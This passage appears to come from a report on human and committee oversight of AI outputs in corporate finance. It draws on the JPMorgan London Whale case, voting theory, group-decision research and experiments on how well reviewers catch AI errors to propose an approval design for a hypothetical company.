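The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of the loss the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the bank over its limit. A new model that gave lower estimates was awaiting approval, and the person building it reported to a trader.

Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes JPMorgan's own task force on the pressure to approve a new model. A trader told the modeller to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook visible flaws, such as the need to copy and paste data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The bank approved the model at the end of January.

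The spreadsheets also contained a formula error. To measure how much a rate had changed, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, according to the task force report quoted in R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?*. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct result is 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet gives 4 ÷ 204, or just under 2%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk.

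In April the bank told investors that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it changed the figure to $129 million, as InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reported. The bank had gone back to the old model by then, so the gap reflects everything that differed between the two models, not just the formula. The low figure made the portfolio look safer while the traders were adding to it, though it did not create the losses.

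#### The quarter-end values

The bank also had to value the portfolio for its accounts. Dealers quote one price to buy a derivative and another to sell it, and the bank normally used the midpoint. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale B* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019) describes how the traders began choosing whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. On a position this large, moving one price by 0.02 percentage points cut the reported loss by $90 million.

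A valuation control group checked the traders' prices at the end of each month. One member tested more than 130 positions in this portfolio, as well as the office's other London portfolios, and had to finish by the third trading day of the next month. The group's rule was to accept any price within the range between the dealers' quotes and move any other price to the nearest edge. If the range ran from 98 to 102, a trader's price of 105 became 102.

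At the end of March the group calculated that the traders' values were $275 million better than midpoint prices would justify. Only $17 million of this fell outside the permitted ranges, so the group asked for an adjustment of that amount. The group's spreadsheet also contained an error. When a similar group from the investment bank corrected it, the difference rose to $512 million, and with prices from independent services it was $767 million.

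The controller's office then examined 18 positions that the traders had held all quarter. In January their prices had been close to the midpoint of the range. By the end of March all 18 were at or near the edge that favoured the traders. If honest deviations were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 18 favouring the traders would be about one in 262,000. The controller's office still concluded that the traders' office had "properly reported" its losses, and the outside auditor agreed.

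The firms on the other side of the trades had less reason to accept the prices. They and JPMorgan had to agree on the trades' value to work out how much collateral each owed the other, and by mid-April ten of the firms were disputing a total of nearly $700 million with the office. The disputes ended after senior managers ordered the traders to use midpoint prices.

In June the task force found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith. The bank restated its first-quarter results in July, cutting revenue by $660 million and net income by $459 million, or 8.5%. JPMorgan Chase (2012) noted in its announcement that the prices had been within limits set by an "independent" control group. It also admitted a material weakness in its controls over the valuation. Prosecutors charged two of the traders with fraud but dropped the case in 2017.

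According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), some of the bank's executives expressed reservations about signing the lower-level certificates that supported the chief executive's own. Senior managers had learned that the control group was ineffective and not independent enough of the traders, but did not properly inform the board's audit committee before the bank filed its quarterly report. The bank paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators.

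After the losses, JPMorgan set its tolerances in dollars. The control group had to get prices from the market rather than from the traders, and to escalate disagreements. Zeissler and Metrick note that the bank also created a monthly valuation forum for the office's chief financial officer, chief risk officer and global controller, who could refer problems to a similar forum for the whole bank. According to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*, the head of the task force said the bank had also added outside experts to a stronger risk committee and tightened its review of models.

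### Effective challenge

JPMorgan's reviewers challenged the traders, but for months very little changed as a result. This fell short of the "effective challenge" that the Federal Reserve asks for in its guidance on model risk. Effective challenge means that objective experts analyse a model critically and bring about appropriate changes, from its development through to monitoring in use. These experts need the expertise, independence and standing described earlier.

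The London Whale reviewers fell short on each count. Errors in the control group's spreadsheet suggest that it lacked expertise or time. The group reported to the chief financial officer of the business whose traders it was checking. The task force found that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it, and that its risk committee seldom met. The person who tested 130 positions alone in a few days had little standing to tell senior traders that their reported losses were half a billion dollars too low. The controller's office had more standing and had the evidence of the 18 prices, but it did not press the point.

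The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. Taken alone, this understates the importance of reporting lines, because a rigorous reviewer may still give in if their boss needs the model approved. But the guidance does tell banks to look for conflicts of interest, such as conflicting incentives between model developers and validators, and to name the individuals responsible for each stage.

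The guidance does not cover generative AI, but Brackwell can apply the same three tests to any reviewer. The controller passed them when reviewing the loan allowance. The controller knew how farmers repay their loans, did not work for the bank that made them, and could send the estimate back. The $3 million increase that followed is good evidence that the challenge was effective. If a committee approves 40 AI outputs in a row without changes, the outputs may all have been good, but someone should check what questions the members asked.

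### Voting rules

A committee of good reviewers still has to turn several opinions into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single voter.

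Suppose three members vote on each output, and each approves a good one 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all three approve a bad output is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that exactly two approve it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%, so a two-thirds rule passes 21.6% of bad outputs. The last column of the table assumes that half the time the members share one judgement because they have all read only the same AI summary.

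| Rule | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | Bad outputs approved, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| At least two of three must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Any one of three can approve | 99.9% | 65.7% | 47.9% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with what they called polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, so the better arrangement depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a 1988 paper they extended the analysis to committees and the number of votes they require.

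If Brackwell's finance committee reviews 100 AI outputs a year and ten are bad, a unanimity rule lets through about one bad output every four years and sends back 24 good ones a year. A two-thirds rule lets through about two bad outputs a year and sends back two or three good ones. If reworking and delaying a good output costs $10,000, unanimity is the better choice when a bad output costs more than about $116,000.

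Shared judgement removes much of the benefit of requiring three votes. When all three members rely on the same summary half the time, a unanimity rule passes six times as many bad outputs as it would with independent members. If they always rely on it, three votes catch no more bad outputs than one. Brackwell could recover most of the loss by having one member always work from the original documents. A unanimity rule would then pass only 5.9% of bad outputs, even if the other two members shared a judgement half the time.

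#### Specialists and strategic votes

Condorcet's result also assumes that every member can judge the whole question, which is unlikely when a company picks members for their different specialities. Suppose a committee of three reviews an output with a legal flaw. The lawyer approves it 30% of the time, but the other two cannot see the flaw and each approve it 90% of the time, as they would a good output. Under a two-thirds rule, the committee approves it 86.4% of the time, because the other members usually outvote the only person who understands the problem. If the lawyer also has a veto, the figure falls to 29.7%.

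In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimous rule can convict more innocent people than a majority rule would. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when everyone else votes to convict, so the juror may reason that the others must have seen strong evidence, and go along with them. A finance committee member who doubts an estimate could reason the same way. Peter Coughlan replied in 2000 that the problem largely disappears if jurors can talk before they vote, or if a split vote leads to a new trial. Brackwell's committee allows for both, since members discuss each output and can send it back for more work.

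### How groups go wrong

Discussion helps only if people say what they know, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member knew only some of the candidate's good points, so the group had to pool its information to see who was best. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, and their members mostly talked about what they all already knew.

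Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups decided better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member held. It made no difference whether they talked in person or through a computer. Most participants were students with no stake in the result, so the effect may differ in size in a company, where members have careers to protect.

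A hidden profile could easily arise over Brackwell's loan allowance. The controller knows that farmers repay once a year, the chief risk officer has heard that a drought is spreading, and the general counsel knows that a large borrower is disputing its contract. Each fact seems minor alone, but together they show that the allowance is too low. All three have read an AI summary that describes the loans as healthy, so they are likely to discuss the summary instead. A similar problem exists lower in companies, where Perkins Coie thinks it rare for anyone to be truly interested in passing information up to the disclosure committee.

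Researchers have tested several remedies:

- Stasser and his colleagues found in the 1990s that groups discussed more of the unshared facts when everyone knew which member was the expert on what.
- Andrea Hollingshead (1996) found that groups meeting in person did better when she asked them to rank all the options instead of just picking the best. Brackwell's committee could rank a low, a middle and a high allowance rather than vote yes or no on one figure.
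- Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members disagreed at the start chose better, even when none of them had favoured the right option.
- Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people paid less attention to new facts once they had learned what the others preferred.

The last two findings count against the common practice of starting a discussion by asking each member for an opinion. It would be better for members to send their facts and a provisional vote to the committee's secretary, who circulates the facts but withholds the votes until after the discussion.

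People also make less effort in groups because they share responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. An emergency is very different from reviewing a committee paper, but people also put less effort into routine group tasks. When Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Latané (1981) asked people to shout as loudly as they could, they shouted less in groups, unless they believed the researchers could measure each person's noise.

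A committee member who would approve 30% of bad outputs when deciding alone might check less carefully with two colleagues to rely on. If all three members each approve 67% of bad outputs as a result, a committee that requires a unanimous vote for approval still lets through 30% of them, the same share as one member deciding alone.

### A design for Brackwell

Brackwell gives the two levels of approval to different people. Its AI committee approves uses and models, and the finance committee approves single outputs. Both hear from the same five parts of the company:

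| Function | On the AI committee | On the finance committee | What the member contributes | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Controller | Chief financial officer | How an error would affect the accounts, forecasts and loan covenants | Yes |
| Legal | In-house lawyer | General counsel | Which laws and contracts apply, and what the company must disclose | Yes |
| Risk | Risk manager | Chief risk officer | How the output could be wrong, and the results of an independent test | Yes |
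| Technology | Head of data | Head of data | Which version and data the system used, what has changed, and how to switch it off | No |
| Business | Manager who wants to use the AI | Manager of the business concerned | Facts about customers and suppliers, and the cost of a delay | No |

Technology and business representatives do not vote, because technology builds or configures the system and the business benefits from it. They attend because they often know things the voters don't. The controller reviews outputs and recommends them to the finance committee, so the controller does not vote there.

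On the finance committee, all three voters must approve a material AI output. The estimates that reach the committee could be wrong by more than $3.75 million, far above the $116,000 at which unanimity becomes worthwhile. If the committee refuses the same output twice, the output goes to the board. The AI committee needs only two votes out of three, because it can approve a small trial and limit the damage from a mistake. But each voter may veto a proposal on grounds within their own field, if they write down what evidence would change their mind. Only the board can override a veto.

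The quorum is all three voters. If two were enough, a unanimous vote would pass 9% of bad outputs instead of 2.7%, and someone could get a weak estimate through by scheduling the vote for a day when the chief risk officer was away. Each voter therefore names a deputy in advance from the same function, who gets the same papers and has the same right to refuse.

Members declare any conflict of interest before they see the papers. A voter who helped to prepare an output, or who would personally gain from it, leaves the discussion and their deputy votes instead. Bonuses are harder to handle because most executives gain when profits rise, and excluding all of them would leave nobody to vote. A deputy who reports to a conflicted member would be little more impartial. If an output could decide whether a bonus is paid, Brackwell therefore sends it to the independent directors on the board's audit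 committee.

#### Urgent decisions

Published disclosure committee charters commonly let the chief executive and chief financial officer take over the committee's responsibilities, for instance when there is no time for a meeting. This allows the company to act when the committee cannot meet, but it removes the committee's check when people are most likely to cut corners, as JPMorgan's model reviewers may have done.

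The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has finished validating it. It suggests paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Brackwell follows the same approach. The chief risk officer and one other voter can approve an urgent action up to a fixed amount, but the approval lapses after five working days unless the full committee confirms it. If the action can't be undone, they must also reach the third voter by phone.

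The urgent procedure does not apply to figures in published accounts. If the committee cannot finish its review in time, a listed US company can notify the SEC and take up to five more days to file a quarterly report, or 15 for an annual one. Filing late is usually better than having to restate the accounts, though investors may take it as a bad sign.

#### Dissent and the person who answers for the result

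Later readers learn more from a two-to-one vote if they know why the third member objected. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a useful public model even though it approves policy rather than company accounts. Its published rules set a quorum of seven. Its minutes, like Brackwell's, name each member who votes against a decision and give the reason.

The record also has to reach people who can act on it. Brackwell's secretary sends any dissent on a material output to the audit committee, and to the chief executive before the report is certified. A member who approves with reservations must also put the reservations in writing. JPMorgan's audit committee might have asked harder questions in 2012 if it had known that executives were reluctant to sign.

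Finally, Brackwell makes one person accountable for each result. COSO says the owner of an AI tool needs both the authority to change it and accountability for what it produces. The bank's credit risk manager is accountable for the loan model, and the controller for the allowance. Before each vote, the controller signs a short statement of what they checked, what they accepted from the AI without checking, and what would make the figure wrong. The controller remains responsible for the allowance after the committee approves it. A year later, the controller compares the allowance with the losses so far and explains the difference to the people who voted for it.

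## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Brackwell's approval thresholds are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of wrong entries. In experiments, people have caught from under 1% to more than 90% of errors, depending on the task, the evidence they had and how many items they had already seen. Much of this research comes from medicine, law and software, and few of the experiments involved accountants.

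### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an accountant at Brackwell approves an AI entry that records an expense as an asset. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a supplier accrual that the AI failed to record.

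Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured how often students missed important events in a simulated flight task. Students who watched the instruments without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to flag, although they had the same instruments.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the clearest estimate for errors of commission, in which reviewers accept a wrong AI suggestion. It describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even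 among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

People also reject correct outputs, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This can cause problems when most outputs are right. Suppose Brackwell's accountants reviewed all 8,000 small entries in a month, caught 60% of the 40 wrong ones and wrongly rejected 1% of the rest. They would reject 24 wrong entries and about 80 correct ones, so more than three quarters of their rejections would be mistakes. A reviewer who keeps learning that the system was right may well stop objecting.

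The main failure seems to depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. This pattern may not be reliable, since the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

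### Lending, hiring and accounting

The largest experiment on lending and hiring decisions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

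About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were as likely to follow it as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led professionals to favour men and biased them against Italian applicants.

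The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion. The reviewers lost much of the AI's accuracy and still adopted some of its discrimination, both of which are bad for a bank.

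The experiment is weaker evidence of how well people catch plain mistakes, because the generic AI was the more accurate of the two on the data used to build it, which gave the professionals a financial reason to accept its discrimination. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Brackwell's bank should probably not expect a loan officer to correct a biased model unless the bank has told the officer which factors to ignore.

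The main field study in accounting is Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), which surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, senior accountants tended to step in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and gained less from using it. CFO Dive, a trade publication, adds that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

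The study does not give a catch rate, and the firms chose whether to use AI, so their staff may differ from other accountants. Choi and Xie registered a plan for an experiment with about 300 accountants partly to deal with this. Their finding still matters for Brackwell, which sends entries with low confidence scores to "an accountant". If that accountant is a junior who approves them anyway, the confidence trigger adds work and catches few errors.

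Auditors have mostly shown the opposite failure, giving AI advice too little weight. In a 2022 study by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues, auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contradicting evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Moone's *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (2026) describes two later experiments by Mark Peecher and colleagues with experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands. Auditors who wrote about their weakest professional skill just before working on a case were more likely than those who wrote about their strongest to discount sound advice from a specialist who relied heavily on AI.

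The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes what seems to be the same case. In every version, the specialist pointed out that the client had proposed an aggressive discount rate for valuing an asset. Only the specialist's reliance on AI varied. An auditor who ignored the advice because the specialist had relied on AI would have been more likely to accept the client's figure. The writing exercise takes little effort, but neither account gives the sample size or the size of the effect, and making auditors more willing to accept AI advice would do harm when the advice is wrong.

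### Reviewing what language models write

The older experiments mostly used a score or a yes-or-no recommendation. Language models produce whole documents, in which a mistake may be one figure among hundreds of correct ones.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct them adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The physicians knew the subject, but they were editing text that already looked finished.

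Reviewers did far worse with a technical report. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted 36 errors in a paper that an AI system had written about its own experiments. Four people had an hour to find them using the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. Four others could also question an AI audit tool with access to the system's records. They found an average of 3.5 each, still missing about nine errors in ten. These averages are rough because the study had only eight participants.

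Legal reviewers did much better when they had a checklist and the AI cited its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, conducted with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, of debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. A court should reject such a case if, for example, the creditor sued too late. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 case files against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, the students used an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and linked it to quotations in the file.

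Students using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on an average requirement and worked 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some that unaided students had avoided. They also rejected many sound cases. When students decided that a case failed the test on payment dates and time limits, they were right only 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it.

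The court itself did worse than either group. It rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had major defects. Its staff spend about four minutes on each case, and cases average 55 pages. The students had both more time and an explicit checklist, so the comparison does not show which of the two explains their better results.

The next table collects these results. The last two rows count defects in court files rather than AI errors, and they are based on only 11 defective cases.

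| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with a paper and its code (*DiscoveryAgent*) | 36 errors in an AI-written paper | Under 1% |
| Four people who also had an AI audit tool (*DiscoveryAgent*) | The same errors | About 10% |
| 20 physicians (PCMED Project, Epocrates) | Errors in four AI-drafted replies | 25% to 35% |
| Law students without AI (Worledge and colleagues) | Defects that should end a debt case | 73% |
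| Law students with AI and citations (Worledge and colleagues) | The same defects | 82% |

The students had to answer a specific question about each requirement, while the physicians and the readers of the technical paper had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. Brackwell's 60% is therefore plausible for an accountant who compares each entry's supplier, amount, account and date with the invoice, but optimistic for a committee member who reads an AI-written memo.

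### Approval fatigue

The best public data on approvals come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 0.5% of Brackwell's entries are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

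An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only six of those. If people and software made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have blocked about 16 of them. Adding a person behind the software would therefore have raised the total from 89.0% to just 89.6%. (Shared blind spots weaken committees in much the same way.)

Anthropic ran this study to justify a product that replaces the approval requests. The testers were also not protecting their own code or money, and people with more to lose might read more carefully. But users' settings suggest that real developers also tire of being asked. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and 62% had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

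For Brackwell, the decline after 50 requests is more worrying than the average. An accountant who approves entries at three minutes each reaches the fiftieth after two and a half hours. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that reviewers engage more with a few meaningful choices than with many small ones, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

### Whether people and AI do better together

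Catching errors is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves the final result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

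People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Most of the experiments had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is how human approval usually works. The outcome depended on who was better to begin with:

| Task in one set of experiments | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
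| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people too often overruled the AI when it was right. If Brackwell's AI reads invoices more accurately than its accountants, asking them to reread every invoice could make the accounts less accurate. The accountants are more likely to help with questions they know more about than the AI does, such as whether a supplier has changed its billing.

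Later work is slightly more encouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero.

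Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation between studies, since none of them varied the feedback itself. In a newer example of a good combination, from Worledge and colleagues, the students scored 78% on payment dates when working alone, the assistant scored 87%, and the two together scored 88%. The one-point gain over the assistant alone could be due to chance, and it would hardly justify the students' time if accuracy were the only reason to have a person decide.

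### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The better an AI system gets, the less often its reviewers see a mistake. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) studied the effect of rarity by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

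Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancer cases into the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

Part of the effect may come from haste. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had pressed the usual button too quickly. In later experiments with more difficult images, similar to airport X-rays, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

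These results apply only partly to accounting. An accountant has minutes rather than the seconds available to someone searching an image, can go back to the invoice, and can settle many questions by comparing two numbers. That should make rare errors easier to catch. But accounting errors take many forms, and an accountant may not know which one to look for, whereas someone searching an image knows what the target looks like. No published experiment seems to have varied the error rate in journal entries and measured the effect on the catch rate.

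It can also be sensible for reviewers to look less carefully when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). If half an hour catches 60% of errors at Brackwell, the formula implies that three minutes would catch about 9% and an hour about 84%.

In a model where a reviewer weighs time spent checking against the harm from errors, the reviewer spends less time checking as errors become rarer, and stops checking below a certain error rate. As long as checking is still worthwhile, a better AI system saves the reviewer time, but the share of outputs that are wrong after review stays the same. A reviewer who overestimates the system's accuracy works faster and lets more errors through.

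Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how people behave. It still suggests an easy precaution of telling reviewers the error rate from the latest sample instead of the supplier's accuracy figure.

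### Which remedies have measured effects

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's answer is one of the best-supported ways to help them catch its errors. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants disliked the ones that worked best. Brackwell's controller already forms a view first, by working out an expected allowance for each type of borrower before opening the estimate. Doing this for $2,000 entries would cost too much.

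Other prompts to think harder vary in their effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people reviewing AI-generated plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Reviewers prompted about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" questions missed the most. The difference was statistically significant but small. A company that adds a prompt to its approval screen should therefore test that particular prompt.

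Showing contrary evidence also seems to help. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that people judged evidence less one-sidedly when told to consider the opposite conclusion, whereas telling them to be fair had little effect. The audit tool in *DiscoveryAgent* similarly let reviewers ask for documentary evidence against a claim. Of the problems these reviewers reported, 42% matched a planted error, compared with 5% in the group without the tool.

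That tool depended on good records. In a separate test, an AI auditor looked for false claims in research reports. On a measure that combines errors found and false alarms, it scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had the system's records and 0.268 when it had only the report. A finance committee that receives only an AI-written summary is in the same position as the auditor with only the report, however carefully its members read.

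Explanations do not reliably help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, and can increase it otherwise. For example, a link to the invoice line containing the amount helps an accountant check it, while a paragraph on why the amount is reasonable may only make the accountant more likely to accept it.

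The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is indirect. Los Angeles court staff had four minutes per case and rejected nothing, while the students had up to ten minutes and found most major defects, but the students also had a checklist. A minimum time per item could stop reviewers from clicking through without reading, but they could leave the screen open and do something else. Limiting how many entries each accountant reviews in a day would be safer for Brackwell.

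The evidence for rotating reviewers is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Airport X-ray screeners in the EU normally stop after 20 minutes because attention is thought to decline. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial on the mammograms of nearly 1.2 million women in England, in which the second reader went through each batch in a different order from the first. If readers tired towards the end of a batch, they would tire on different cases and catch more between them. They did not detect more cancers. The decline in Anthropic's study was steep, so rotation may still help with permission requests, but nobody seems to have tested it on accounting reviews.

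Whether accountability improves people's judgment depends on what they are accountable for. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other goals, such as speed, did not have this effect. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people judged better when they had to explain how they reached a decision, and sometimes worse when they were accountable only for the result. Brackwell's controller already has to explain how she or he reached the loan allowance and answer for the result.

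### Measuring the catch rate

Because results vary so much between tasks, Brackwell should measure its own catch rate. The usual way is to plant errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In accounting, it could work as follows:

1. A risk manager who does not supervise the reviewers copies some real entries and introduces errors like those found in the past, such as a wrong account, a wrong amount or a duplicate invoice.
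2. The risk manager adds two of these a month to the 154 entries that the accounting team samples, and marks them in a separate log so that the system can never post them.
3. An error counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. Rejecting the entry for an unrelated reason doesn't count.
4. After each review, the risk manager tells the accountant about any planted error they missed.
5. The risk manager also records how often reviewers reject correct entries.

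After ten months, the reviewers have seen 20 planted errors. If they found 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were below 36%, the reviewers would be very unlikely to find 12 or more, and if it were above 81%, they would be very unlikely to find 12 or fewer. If they had found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%.

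Before review, 0.5% of entries are wrong, or 40 out of 8,000. If reviewers looked at every entry and caught 60% of the errors, 16 wrong entries, or 0.2%, would remain. At the ends of the interval, about 26 would remain with a catch rate of 36% and about 8 with one of 81%. The $13,300 approval threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the catch rate. It would be about $22,000 at 36% and $9,900 at 81%.

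An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors were wrong amounts and 10 were expenses recorded as assets, and the reviewers found all the wrong amounts but only two of the misrecorded expenses. They would score 60% overall but catch only a fifth of the errors that could add up to a material misstatement. Brackwell should report the rate for each type, even though the separate estimates are less precise.

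Planted errors may also make reviewers look better than they are. The sample normally contains less than one real error a month, so adding two more than triples the share of wrong entries. If accountants miss more errors when errors are rare, they will do worse on ordinary entries than on the test. The extra errors also have a benefit. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards.

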